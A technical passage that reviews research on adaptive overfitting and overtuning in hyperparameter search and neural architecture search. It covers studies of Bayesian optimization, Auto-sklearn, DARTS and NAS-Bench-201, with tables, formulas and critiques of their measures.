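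Those 14 regression results aren't reliable either. The reported p-values are consistent with a test that treats the 25,000 configurations for each dataset as independent, although the 250 from one search share their validation rows and influence one another. One regression dataset has a strong negative correlation, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰², which adaptive overfitting can't explain. The measure is also less reliable for regression, because the root-mean-square error of a fixed model is slightly too low on average in a small sample. These objections weaken the evidence for adaptive overfitting in classification much less, since the correlations there are larger and nearly always positive. For regression, it would be safer to say that the effect looks weak than that it is absent, because the configuration selected by Bayesian optimization had a larger gap than the one selected by random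 search on 15 of the 16 datasets.

### How much adaptation adds to the gap

The mean gap was 3.3 points on two-class datasets and 2.9 points on multiclass datasets, and the median was 2.3 points for both. The means include selection-based overfitting and combine results from validation sets of different sizes. Datasets with more than 3,000 cases had 500 validation rows, while smaller ones used a fifth of their cases, sometimes as few as 100. The per-dataset results allow a comparison of these means with random search under the same conditions.

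| Averages after 250 steps | Two-class datasets | Multiclass datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, random search | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Gap, Bayesian optimization | 3.3 points | 2.9 points |
| Bayesian optimization's lead in validation accuracy | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Bayesian optimization's lead in test accuracy | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

Most of the gap in Bayesian optimization would therefore have existed without adaptation. Its configurations were still better on average than those from random search, but only about a quarter of their lead in validation score was real on two-class datasets, and about a third on multiclass datasets.

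In the table, Bayesian optimization added 1.1 points to the gap on multiclass datasets and only 0.5 on two-class ones. Yet Schröder and colleagues report significantly weaker correlations on the multiclass datasets, in line with a theoretical prediction that more classes make adaptive overfitting harder. A correlation measures how regularly the gap rises, so it can be low even where the rise is large. The thesis version found no connection between the number of classes and either measure.

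Schröder and colleagues then varied the size of the validation set from 100 to 10,000 rows on four two-class datasets, always training on 1,000 rows. With more validation rows, the selected configurations did better on test data and the gap shrank for both methods, but it shrank more slowly for Bayesian optimization. On Adult, Bayesian optimization's gap was 1.1 times as large as random search's with 100 validation rows and 3.3 times as large with 5,000. The other three datasets gave similar results. The team concluded that adaptive overfitting persists even with thousands of validation rows.

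The ratio may also rise because Bayesian optimization chooses among configurations that are closer in quality. Random search over 17 classifiers and their hyperparameters produces many poor configurations and only a few near the top. With 5,000 rows, the noise is small compared with the differences among them, so the truly best one usually wins and its score contains little luck. Bayesian optimization evaluates many good configurations of nearly equal quality, so noise has more influence on which one wins, even if none of the proposals is overfitted to the validation rows. Because the ratio compares only the selected configurations, it doesn't separate this effect from adaptive overfitting in the proposals.

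Results on one dataset with 500 validation rows suggest that part of what Bayesian optimization adds to the gap is ordinary selection among better candidates. The selected classifiers were right only about 50.5% of the time on new cases, so all the candidates were almost equally useless. The formula for the best of 250 equal candidates predicts a gap of 6.3 points. Random search had a gap of 5.8 points and Bayesian optimization 6.2, a ratio of less than 1.1. On the other ten two-class datasets with 500 rows, the average gaps were 1.0 and 1.6 points respectively. The extra gap therefore almost disappeared where random search was also choosing among near-equals. However, this is only one dataset, and its correlation between step and gap was among the strongest in the study.

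On Adult, test accuracy hardly improved after about 100 steps, while the incumbent's validation accuracy kept rising, especially with Bayesian optimization. Someone who saw only the validation scores would have had good reason to continue the search.

### The Auto-sklearn study and later evidence

Not every study has linked longer searches to larger gaps. Fabris and Freitas (2019), in *Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool*, ran Auto-sklearn, an AutoML tool built on SMAC, for 30 hours on each of 17 datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The validation score was on average 0.026 higher than the test score.

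Depending on the dataset, Auto-sklearn completed between 8 and 428 steps in that time. Across the 17 datasets, the correlation between the number of steps and the gap was 0.31, with a p-value of 0.23. Fabris and Freitas had expected longer searches to overfit more and called the result unexpected.

Schröder and colleagues name two limits on how far these results generalize. Fabris and Freitas ran Auto-sklearn only once per dataset, and single runs vary a great deal. Auto-sklearn also combines up to 50 of its best models into an ensemble, which tends to improve performance on new data and so narrows the gap. Ensembling alone does not prevent overfitting, since the majority vote in Blum and Hardt's attack is also an ensemble, but Auto-sklearn combines trained models with real predictive ability.

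The design of the comparison probably matters at least as much. Schröder and colleagues compared early and late steps on the same dataset, whereas Fabris and Freitas compared different datasets that allowed different numbers of steps. A dataset that is quick to process may differ from a slow one in size, difficulty and noise, all of which affect the gap. With 17 datasets and a correction for 12 tests, a correlation had to reach about 0.66 to be significant, so Fabris and Freitas could easily have missed a moderate effect.

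Some of its runs do look like overfitting. On three datasets (german credit, dorothea and secom), the validation score rose during the search while the test score fell. Their final gaps were 0.075, 0.088 and 0.174, together more than three quarters of the total across all 17 datasets. All three had fewer than 1,100 cases for training and validation combined. On 11 of the 17 datasets, the final test score was within 0.01 of the score after the first step, so there had been little to gain from searching.

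Other studies of Bayesian optimization have reached different conclusions about overfitting. According to Schröder and colleagues, Lévesque found significant meta-overfitting in 2018 when tuning support vector machines, a type of classifier, on 118 datasets. The most recent study, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations*, found less. None of the search methods it compared overfitted so much that it should have stopped early. One method, active testing, had a somewhat larger gap between validation and test results than the rest when it chose algorithms as well as their settings. When the methods tuned only hyperparameters, validation and test results stopped improving at the same time, which suggests that the methods had exhausted a limited search space.

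These results describe the incumbents, so they can't show whether the proposals as a whole were drifting toward the validation rows. A small drift like the one on Adult could exist without making validation and test results differ much. Nobody seems to have repeated Schröder's step-by-step measurement on new datasets or with another Bayesian optimization program, so the direct evidence for adaptive overfitting in this setting comes from one research group and one program, SMAC3.

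## When longer tuning selects a worse model

In Cawley and Talbot's experiment on artificial data, tuning beyond a certain point made the models worse. An inflated validation score doesn't by itself make the search select a worse model. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a search with two configurations. The first has a validation error of 30% and a true error of 40%, and the second has 20% and 35%. The second configuration's validation error is too low by 15 points, compared with 10 for the first, but the search still selects the better one.

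### Overtuning and relative overtuning

Schneider and colleagues define overtuning at step t by comparing the current incumbent with all incumbents so far:

$$\mathrm{ot}_t = \mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^{*}) - \min_{t' \le t} \mathrm{test}(\lambda_{t'}^{*}).$$

It is zero if no earlier incumbent had a lower true error, and positive if the search has replaced a better configuration with a worse one. To compare runs on different datasets, they divide this loss by the best improvement over the first configuration that any incumbent achieved:

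$$\widetilde{\mathrm{ot}}_t = \frac{\mathrm{ot}_t}{\mathrm{test}(\lambda_1^{*}) - \min_{t' \le t} \mathrm{test}(\lambda_{t'}^{*})}.$$

A relative overtuning of 0.1 means that tuning later lost a tenth of its best gain over the first configuration tried. At 1, the whole gain is lost, and above 1, the final configuration is worse than the first.

Take again the invented search with four configurations, this time following the incumbent. The errors and gaps are in percentage points.

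| Step | Incumbent | Validation error | Test error | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning | Relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\lambda_1$ | 16.0 | 15.6 | −0.4 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | $\lambda_2$ | 14.2 | 14.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $\lambda_2$ | 14.2 | 14.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $\lambda_4$ | 13.8 | 14.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.23 |

The best gain was 15.6 − 14.3 = 1.3 points, and the last step lost 0.3 of it, so relative overtuning is 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23. That step lowered validation error by 0.4 points but widened the gap between validation and test error by 0.7, which produced the 0.3 points of overtuning. In general, since test error is validation error plus the gap, a new incumbent has higher test error than the old one exactly when the gap grows by more than validation error falls.

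Schneider and colleagues also use test regret, which is the final incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error among all configurations tried. Test regret is never smaller than overtuning. If $\lambda_3$ had a test error of 14.0%, test regret would be 0.6 points, but overtuning would still be 0.3 points because $\lambda_3$ never became the incumbent.

None of these measures shows which of two searches produced the better model. Schneider and colleagues compare two searches. The first tries one configuration, which has a true error of 35%. The second tries ten and ends with one at 22%, although an earlier incumbent had a true error of 20%. Only the second search overtuned, but its final error is 13 percentage points lower than the first's.

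The relative measure also depends heavily on the size of the best gain. If that gain had been 0.2 points instead of 1.3, the same loss of 0.3 points would give a relative overtuning of 1.5, which counts as severe.

### How often it happens

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven published collections of tuning results that record validation and test errors for many configurations. The configurations came from random search or from a fixed grid, which can imitate random search if its points are visited in random order. The table lists the maximum number of runs each design allows, calculated by multiplying its numbers of algorithms, datasets, error measures and repetitions.

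| Collection | What it covers | Configurations per run | Runs, at most | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Small neural networks, 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | 16 | Almost none |
| PD1 | Deep networks, 18 tasks | 1,300 or more | 36 | Minimal |
| LCBench | Neural networks, 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | 70 | Minimal |
| WDTB | 8 algorithms, 45 tabular datasets | About 400 | About 360 | Highest in classification scored by accuracy |
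| TabRepo | 9 algorithms, 175 tabular datasets | 30 to about 200 | About 4,700 | In over half of runs, severe in over 15% |
| Reshuffling data | 4 algorithms, 10 two-class tabular datasets | 500 | 14,400 | In over half of runs, severe in over 15% |
| TabZilla | About 20 algorithms, 176 tabular datasets | About 29 | About 140,000 | Higher with two classes than with more |

In about 38.5% of runs, tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues excluded these runs because dividing by a gain near zero gives meaningless ratios. Among the rest, about 60% had no overtuning, 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1, and 90% stayed below 1. In the remaining 10%, the model that tuning selected did worse on the test set than the one it started from.

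That 10% is a share of only the runs that were not excluded. The severe cases make up about 6% of all runs, but the excluded runs may include more that ended worse than they began. If every later incumbent was worse than the first configuration, the best gain is zero and the run is excluded, even though tuning only made the model worse. The share of all runs that ended worse than they began is therefore at least about 6% and could be well above 10%.

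The pooled percentages also depend on which collections supplied the most runs. TabZilla could supply nearly nine tenths of them. Unless the filters removed most of its runs, the percentages mainly describe random searches of about 29 configurations on tabular data. The reshuffling data are a closer match for a search of several hundred configurations on a small table, and their rates are higher.

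Noise in the test set makes measured overtuning larger, on average, than true overtuning. The calculation estimates true errors from a finite set of test rows, and the minimum in the formula tends to pick an incumbent that was lucky on those rows. Even if two incumbents are equally good, the later one will look worse about half the time. This matters most for tiny losses, and less for a run that ends several points worse than it began.

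*TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, compares the models selected after trying at most 25, 50, 100 and 200 configurations. It flags a dataset if the validation score has improved since the 25-configuration cap while the test score has fallen. Unlike a ratio, this check doesn't divide by small gains, but it counts a fall of any size, so test noise can still trigger the flag.

### Search length, data and algorithm

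The three collections with the longest searches had the least overtuning. But those collections also differ from the others in their data, algorithms and error measures, so this doesn't show that long searches are safe. Schneider and colleagues studied search length within the same runs using the reshuffling data, which Nagler and colleagues produced in 2024 for a study of changing data splits. These data cover every combination of four algorithms, three error measures, three dataset sizes and four validation schemes. The datasets have 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows for training and validation together. Holdout validation sets aside a fifth of these rows for validation, so the smallest validation sets have 100 rows.

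Schneider and colleagues fitted mixed models, regressions that give every dataset and random seed its own baseline. The first model predicts the odds that a search has any overtuning at a given point, that is, the probability of overtuning divided by the probability of none. With b as the share of the 500 configurations evaluated so far, search length changes the logarithm of the odds by

$$2.26\,b - 1.50\,b^2.$$

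The odds of overtuning roughly double by the halfway point, peak after about 380 configurations and then hardly change. For a linear model tuned for accuracy with holdout validation on a typical dataset of 500 rows, the probability is about 34% after 250 configurations, 37% at the peak and 34% at the end. The small decline may be due to the choice of curve, since a quadratic that flattens eventually turns down. The curve also fits badly at the start, where it gives a probability of about 20% even though overtuning is impossible with a single configuration.

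In random search, the risk may flatten simply because the incumbent rarely changes late in the search. Overtuning can begin only when the incumbent changes, and if no two scores tie, configuration t has a 1/t chance of beating everything before it. A search of 500 configurations therefore has about 6.8 incumbents on average, 6.1 of them in the first half, and each doubling of the search adds only about 0.7 more. If this explanation is right, the risk may keep rising slowly in much longer searches, but 500 configurations are too few to tell.

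A second model covers only the cases with overtuning and predicts the size of relative overtuning. Going from the start of the search to the end raises the typical size by only about a fifth, and the other factors have larger effects. The table gives some coefficients from both models as multipliers, so 0.53 means that the odds fall by 47%.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning where it occurs |
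|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rows instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 rows instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of holdout | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of holdout | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| AUROC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network instead of linear model | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
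| XGBoost instead of linear model | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of linear model | × 5.0 | × 15 |

More data and steadier validation scores make overtuning both rarer and smaller, as expected if noise causes it. Tuning on log loss, which scores the probabilities a classifier assigns instead of just its final answers, leads to overtuning slightly more often than tuning on accuracy, but the overtuning is less than half as large.

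The algorithm has the largest effect. XGBoost and CatBoost build long sequences of small decision trees and are far more flexible than a linear model. But CatBoost's multiplier of 15 probably overstates how badly it overtunes. In the corresponding model of test regret, the neural network does worst and CatBoost second worst. CatBoost may have less to gain from tuning, which would raise the ratio even when the absolute loss is modest. The ranking also varies between collections. In WDTB and TabZilla, neural networks overtuned more than tree-based boosting, which was relatively robust.

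The models also predict that the linear model tuned for accuracy with holdout validation on 500 rows ends with meta-overfitting of about 3.0 percentage points and test regret of about 1.1 points. Overtuning can't exceed test regret, so the predicted error in the reported score is almost three times the largest loss in test accuracy that overtuning could have caused.

Schneider and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn that even negligible effects look significant in samples this large. The second model used more than 260,000 observations, but they come from 14,400 searches on ten datasets, and many are successive points in the same search. The models also leave out interactions, so the estimated benefit of cross-validation, for example, is the same for every algorithm. The directions of the large effects are believable, but the multipliers could easily change with ten other datasets.

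### Bayesian optimization compared with random search

Nagler's data also include runs of two Bayesian optimization programs, HEBO and SMAC3, with 250 configurations each, scored by AUROC. Schneider and colleagues compared these runs with the first 250 configurations of random search.

| Difference from random search | HEBO | SMAC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of any overtuning | 9% higher | 21% higher |
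| Relative overtuning where it occurs | 26% lower | 23% lower |
| Final meta-overfitting, in AUROC | 0.0016 higher, not significant | 0.0038 higher |
| Final test regret, in AUROC | 0.0021 lower | 0.0003 lower, not significant |

Bayesian optimization thus overtunes slightly more often but loses a smaller part of its gain. This is compatible with the larger meta-overfitting that Schröder and colleagues found with SMAC3. A search can produce a more inflated validation score and still select a better model if its validation error falls by more than the gap between validation and test error grows.

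Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate may smooth over some of the noise and guide the search toward regions that perform well in general. Relative overtuning could also be lower because Bayesian optimization usually finds better configurations. This increases the best gain, which is the denominator of relative overtuning, so the ratio would fall even if the absolute loss stayed the same.

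Test regret has a similar weakness because it compares the winner only with other configurations from the same search. Late in a Bayesian search, many candidates perform nearly equally, so picking the wrong one barely affects test performance, whether or not the whole group is better than what random search found. Schneider and colleagues take HEBO's lower regret as a sign that it finds configurations that generalize better, but they write in their appendix that comparing searches that tried different configurations also requires the final test performance. Schröder's results favour Bayesian optimization on that measure, but by small margins.

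Reshuffling, which gives every configuration a new random split into training and validation rows, can inflate the winner's score while improving the choice of configuration. Schneider and colleagues found that, with holdout validation and AUROC, it raised final meta-overfitting by 0.055, a large amount on a scale from 0 to 1. It also cut the odds of overtuning by 23% and lowered test regret by 0.006. With separate splits, the scores share less noise, so the winner's score contains more luck, but chance features of one split can no longer favour a whole family of similar configurations. On average across all measures and validation schemes, however, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning.

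Early stopping reduces overtuning but often doesn't produce a better model. Schneider and colleagues ran HEBO with a rule that ends the search once further gains look small compared with the noise. Under five-fold cross-validation, the rule reduced the odds of overtuning by 42%. But it made the final model worse nearly as often as it made it better, because it sometimes ended the search before HEBO had found a good configuration.

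### Neural networks and language models

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data and from algorithms that train in minutes. PD1, the main exception among the seven collections, covers networks such as ResNets and Transformers on image and text tasks, and it had little overtuning. But it varied only four training settings, so it can't show what happens when a search may also change the architecture.

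The 36,000 models that Fregonara and colleagues trained put an upper limit on overtuning in somewhat larger networks. Their gap Δ, the extra test accuracy from choosing by test score, is the test regret of a validation-tuned search, and overtuning can't exceed that regret. Average overtuning in those searches was therefore below 0.2 points for every architecture on CIFAR-10. The limit is much looser on the small language tasks, where they fine-tuned Transformers with 12 to 142 million parameters.

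The most direct measurement on language models comes from a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026). Agbaria ran 480 searches of 30 configurations each on four pretrained models with 2 to 33 million parameters. The two tasks were judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2) and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

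| Task | Validation examples | Final meta-overfitting | Final overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8,980 | 0.2 points | 0.04 points |
| BoolQ | 1,257 | Just under 0.9 points | 0.28 points |

Sampling error accounts for most of the difference in meta-overfitting. With accuracies of around 90% on SST-2 and 70% on BoolQ, a single validation score on BoolQ is about four times as noisy as one on SST-2. Agbaria also selected from more scores than there were configurations, evaluating each model five times per pass through the training data and keeping its best validation score. With two to five passes per model, the winner of a 30-configuration search had the best of several hundred scores.

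The models with 2 to 4 million parameters overtuned more than those with about 32 million, mainly on BoolQ. This runs against the pattern in Schneider's data, where flexible algorithms did worse than a linear model. But it is weak evidence about size, because each group had only two models and the larger ones often got stuck at low accuracy.

Agbaria also found more overtuning with Bayesian optimization than with random search, and noted that this seems to contradict Schneider and colleagues. However, Agbaria averaged the absolute loss over all runs, including those without overtuning, while Schneider and colleagues found a reduction in the relative loss among runs that did overtune. Both results could occur if Bayesian optimization overtunes more often but also has a larger best gain. The difference in the thesis is also small, and it is uncertain because the data violated the assumptions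 of the statistical test that Agbaria tried.

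## Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search runs the same loop over possible layouts of a neural network. Training every candidate in full takes a great deal of compute, so most searches score candidates with a faster approximation and fully train only the winner. The winner can then perform worse than expected, either because it scored well on the validation images by chance or because the approximation favoured the wrong layouts. Researchers have called both problems overfitting, although more validation data would reduce only the first.

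### Cells, operations and connections

Many searches design a cell, a small block that researchers stack repeatedly to form the network. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) used cells with seven nodes for image networks. Two nodes receive the outputs of the previous two cells, four do the processing, and one collects the results. Each of the four processing nodes may receive input from any earlier node, which makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 possible connections.

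Each connection can use one of eight operations: four kinds of convolution (a filter that slides over the image), two kinds of pooling (which summarizes small patches), a skip connection that passes the data on unchanged, and "zero", which means no connection. Only the convolutions have weights to learn. The network uses two kinds of cell, one of which shrinks the image, and each kind has 14 connections, so the search has to rate 2 × 14 × 8 = 224 combinations of connection and operation.

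The direct search method trains each candidate network separately and compares validation scores. Evolutionary algorithms do this by keeping a population of architectures and repeatedly altering and recombining the best ones. According to Liu and colleagues, one evolutionary search took 3,150 GPU days (days of work for one graphics processor), and a reinforcement learning search took 2,000.

### Training one shared network

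DARTS, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs only a few GPU days because it trains a single network that contains all the candidates. Every connection carries all eight operations at once, and its output is their weighted average:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\, o(x).$$

The numbers $\alpha_o$ are the architecture parameters. Because they vary continuously, the search can adjust them by gradient descent, as training does with ordinary weights. The objective has two levels:

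$$\min_{\alpha}\ L_{\mathrm{val}}(w^{*}(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{where} \quad w^{*}(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\mathrm{train}}(w, \alpha).$$

The inner problem fits the weights w to the training data for a given architecture. The outer problem picks the architecture whose fitted weights give the lowest validation loss. Re-solving the inner problem after every small change in the architecture parameters α would be too slow, so DARTS alternates between one step on α and one step on w. In the α step, it estimates the effect of training from a single hypothetical training step of size ξ.

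At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the two strongest incoming operations at each processing node and removes the rest. Liu and colleagues then discarded the shared weights, built a larger network from the cell and trained it from scratch. This network reached a test error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, competitive with the results of searches that used far more computation.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the one-step shortcut with a toy problem that has one architecture parameter and one weight:

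$$L_{\mathrm{train}} = (w - \alpha)^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{val}} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1.$$

Full training gives w = α. The validation loss is then $(\alpha - 1)^2$, so the best architecture is α = 1. If the α step ignores how w will change with α (ξ = 0), its gradient is w − 2, and the procedure settles at w = α = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. Nothing in this example is random, so the whole error comes from setting ξ = 0. Setting ξ = 0.5 gives the correct α = 1, but only because a single training step of that size happens to reach w = α in this example.

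### Separating luck from proxy mismatch

Proxy mismatch is a disagreement between the cheap evaluation in the search and the final training. It is a systematic error, like a flaw in a world model that more data from the same source wouldn't reveal. For an architecture α, the difference between the final test error and the validation error seen in the search splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{test}_{\mathrm{final}} - \widehat{\mathrm{val}}_{\mathrm{search}} = \left(\mathrm{test}_{\mathrm{search}} - \widehat{\mathrm{val}}_{\mathrm{search}}\right) + \left(\mathrm{test}_{\mathrm{final}} - \mathrm{test}_{\mathrm{search}}\right).$$

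The first bracket measures meta-overfitting by comparing the same network's results on two sets of images. The second compares two networks on the same images and is usually negative, because the final network is larger and trains for longer. This difference misleads the search only if some architectures improve much more than others.

### Overfitting to the validation images

In *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020) studied networks with 14 positions, each holding one of two convolution blocks or a skip connection, which gives 208,537 distinct architectures. They trained one shared network on 40,000 images from CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. Then they scored every architecture, using its share of those weights, on 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. Each architecture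 kept the same weights for both scores, so any difference between the two rankings comes from the images.

One study compared two evolutionary algorithms with random search and a simple local search. The local search starts from a random architecture, goes through the positions in random order and keeps the best option at each one. All the methods searched for networks that were accurate and efficient to run, and the study summarized each result by how good a range of trade-offs it offered between the two goals.

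The evolutionary algorithms found architectures with higher validation scores than local search did, but on test data they lost their lead to local search between 100 and 18,000 evaluations. Den Ottelander and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a search that is better at finding high validation scores also finds more scores that are high by chance. By 100,000 evaluations, the three methods no longer differed significantly. Each had evaluated almost half of all the architectures, so they had probably found mostly the same top-scoring ones.

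The lead that the evolutionary algorithms lost had been small. After about 700 evaluations, the differences between the three methods on validation data weren't significant at the 99% level. The best validation accuracy was 70.5%, so a single score had a standard error of about 0.46 points, and the formula for the best of 10,000 equal candidates gives a bias of at most 1.8 points. The bias was probably smaller, because networks that share weights make similar mistakes. The evolutionary algorithms also may not have overtuned, since they could lose a lead without their own test results getting worse. Random search had the worst results on both sets of images.

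The team repeated the comparison with 104 billion possible architectures, briefly training each candidate further before scoring it. The gap between local search and the evolutionary algorithms was again smaller on test data than on validation data, and the most accurate networks that one evolutionary algorithm found were less accurate on new images. With only six runs each, the three methods showed no significant final differences.

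A search over billions of architectures need not overfit the validation set badly. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates the search could have tried. For 208,537 fixed networks and 10,000 validation images, Hoeffding's inequality puts all the scores within 2.8 points of the true accuracy with 95% probability. For 104 billion networks, the margin is 3.8 points. The bound holds for any search method, however adaptive, because the list of candidates is fixed before the first query. The $\sqrt{T/n}$ rate applies to searches that can create candidates outside a list fixed in advance.

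DARTS has infinitely many candidates, because its architecture parameters are continuous. Oymak, Li and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Architecture Search with Train-Validation Split*, handle this case by counting parameters instead of architectures. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau}$,

$$\sup_{\alpha} \left|\mathrm{test}(\alpha) - \widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\alpha)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{C(\bar{h} + \tau)}{n}},$$

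where n is the number of validation examples, C a constant and $\bar{h}$ the effective number of architecture parameters times a logarithmic factor. That factor depends on how strongly a small change in α can alter the trained network's output. Once n is well above $\bar{h}$, the validation loss is close to the test loss for all architectures at once, even if every one of them fits the training data perfectly.

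Oymak and colleagues tested how validation-set size affects overfitting in DARTS, which has 224 architecture parameters. They trained the shared network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied the validation set from 20 to 1,000 images. With about 250 or more validation images, validation error followed test error closely. With 100 or fewer, the search overfitted, and the gap between validation and test error grew as the search went on. They point out that validation sets are usually much larger than 250 images.

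The theorem assumes that the weights depend only on α and the training data. In DARTS, each weight step also depends on earlier values of α, which the validation data have influenced. The experiment includes this indirect influence and still shows a small gap. But both the theorem and the experiment concern the shared network with all its operations mixed together, so they can't show how well the network will perform after it is pruned and retrained.

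### How DARTS selects bad architectures

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) examined that final network in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*. They ran DARTS on four reduced search spaces and three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In three of the spaces, almost all the connections became skip connections. In the fourth, DARTS could choose between a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. On CIFAR-10, it chose noise for five of the eight operations in the cell.

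Every five epochs (passes through the data) during these searches, the team took the architecture that DARTS currently ranked highest and retrained it from scratch. The validation error of the shared network converged normally in every case, but the test error of the retrained networks started to rise after a certain number of search epochs. In a space of 81 architectures, all of which the team had trained beforehand, DARTS came close to the best one and then moved away from it after about 40 epochs.

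Zela and colleagues linked the decline to how sharply the validation loss curves as the architecture parameters change. They measured this curvature by λ, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Near a minimum, moving the parameters by a distance d raises the loss by up to about $\lambda d^2/2$. Removing all but the strongest operations moves the parameters a long way, so it can raise the loss much more where λ is high. Across 24 architectures from one search space, λ had a correlation of 0.867 with final test error.

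Their remedy stops the search when curvature rises too fast. It smooths λ over neighbouring epochs and compares the value at epoch i with the value five epochs earlier. If

$$\frac{\bar{\lambda}(i-5)}{\bar{\lambda}(i)} < 0.75,$$

meaning that curvature has grown by more than a third, it returns the architecture from epoch i − 5. The table gives the average final test error over three runs, without and with early stopping.

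| Operations available | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected per connection | 4.66% → 3.05% | 29.93% → 28.90% | 9.88% → 2.80% |
| Convolution, skip | 4.42% → 3.41% | 28.75% → 24.68% | 3.69% → 2.68% |
| Convolution, skip, zero | 4.12% → 3.71% | 29.01% → 26.99% | 4.00% → 2.78% |
| Convolution, noise | 6.95% → 4.17% | 24.77% → 23.90% | 2.90% → 2.55% |

The average error fell in all 12 settings, but in a few the drop was smaller than the variation between runs. Stopping based on validation error would have been useless because that error never showed any sign of a problem.

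Zela and colleagues concluded that the architecture parameters had overfitted to the validation set. But they compared the validation error of one network with the test error of another, so their result combines overfitting with proxy mismatch, the difference in performance between the network used in the search and the final one. Several details point to proxy mismatch. When they removed the weaker operations but kept the same weights and validation images, accuracy sometimes fell sharply where the validation loss had high curvature. The images were the same, so the change to the network caused the fall. Operations without weights also dominated on all three datasets, whereas overfitting to particular validation images should favour different operations on different datasets.

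Stronger regularization during the search made the contrast between the two networks even clearer. The team hid parts of the images and randomly switched off parts of the shared network, with a probability that rose to a set maximum. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over three runs, with the maximum set to 0 and to 0.6.

| Operations available | Validation accuracy in the search | Final test accuracy |
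|---|---|---|
| Two preselected per connection | 87.1% → 79.1% | 95.3% → 96.9% |
| Convolution, skip | 88.4% → 79.9% | 95.6% → 96.4% |
| Convolution, skip, zero | 88.9% → 79.9% | 95.9% → 96.0% |
| Convolution, noise | 86.5% → 74.6% | 93.1% → 96.5% |

Search scores fell by 8 to 12 points while the final networks improved. Zela and colleagues interpret this as less overfitting of the architecture parameters. However, their final training always used the same two techniques, so adding them to the search also made evaluation during the search more like the final evaluation. Curvature doesn't fully explain the quality of the final networks either. In the first search space, a maximum of 0.6 gave higher average curvature than a maximum of 0.2, but better final networks.

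A comparison with random search suggests that the strength of the optimizer also mattered. Random search that scored candidates with shared weights, as DARTS does, found a better final network than DARTS in nine of the 12 settings. The three exceptions were all in the search space with the noise operation. Shared weights therefore didn't necessarily lead to a poor choice, but DARTS could exploit errors in the resulting scores much more than random search did.

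### How well cheap scores rank architectures

Researchers can measure proxy mismatch more directly with tabular benchmarks, which are published tables of training results for every architecture in a small search space. NAS-Bench-201 covers 15,625 architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. In *Neighborhood-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021) used it to compare rankings by search-time validation score with rankings by final test performance. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.66 means that 83% of pairs are in the same order.

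*Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) ranks the same architectures without training them, using two scores. The condition number estimates how easily a network will train, and the number of linear regions into which the network divides its inputs measures how complex a function it can represent. Neither score uses labels, so neither can overfit to a validation set.

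| Score used for ranking | Kendall's tau with test ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number, reversed | 0.42 | 71% |
| Number of linear regions | 0.50 | 75% |
| Search-time validation score | 0.64–0.66 | 82–83% |
| The same, averaged over similar architectures | 0.74–0.77 | 87–89% |

The two scores that can't overfit to validation data are also the least accurate. The last row suggests that part of the disagreement is random, because averaging over similar architectures removes noise but keeps any error they share. That noise can come from both the random starting weights and the choice of validation images.

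Wang and colleagues took the 100 architectures with the lowest validation errors on CIFAR-10 and compared the 50 whose neighbours had similar scores with the 50 whose neighbours' scores varied more. Although both groups had a search-time error of about 14.6%, the first group had lower test errors after final training, with 6.23% against 6.66% on CIFAR-10 and 28.9% against 30.0% on CIFAR-100.

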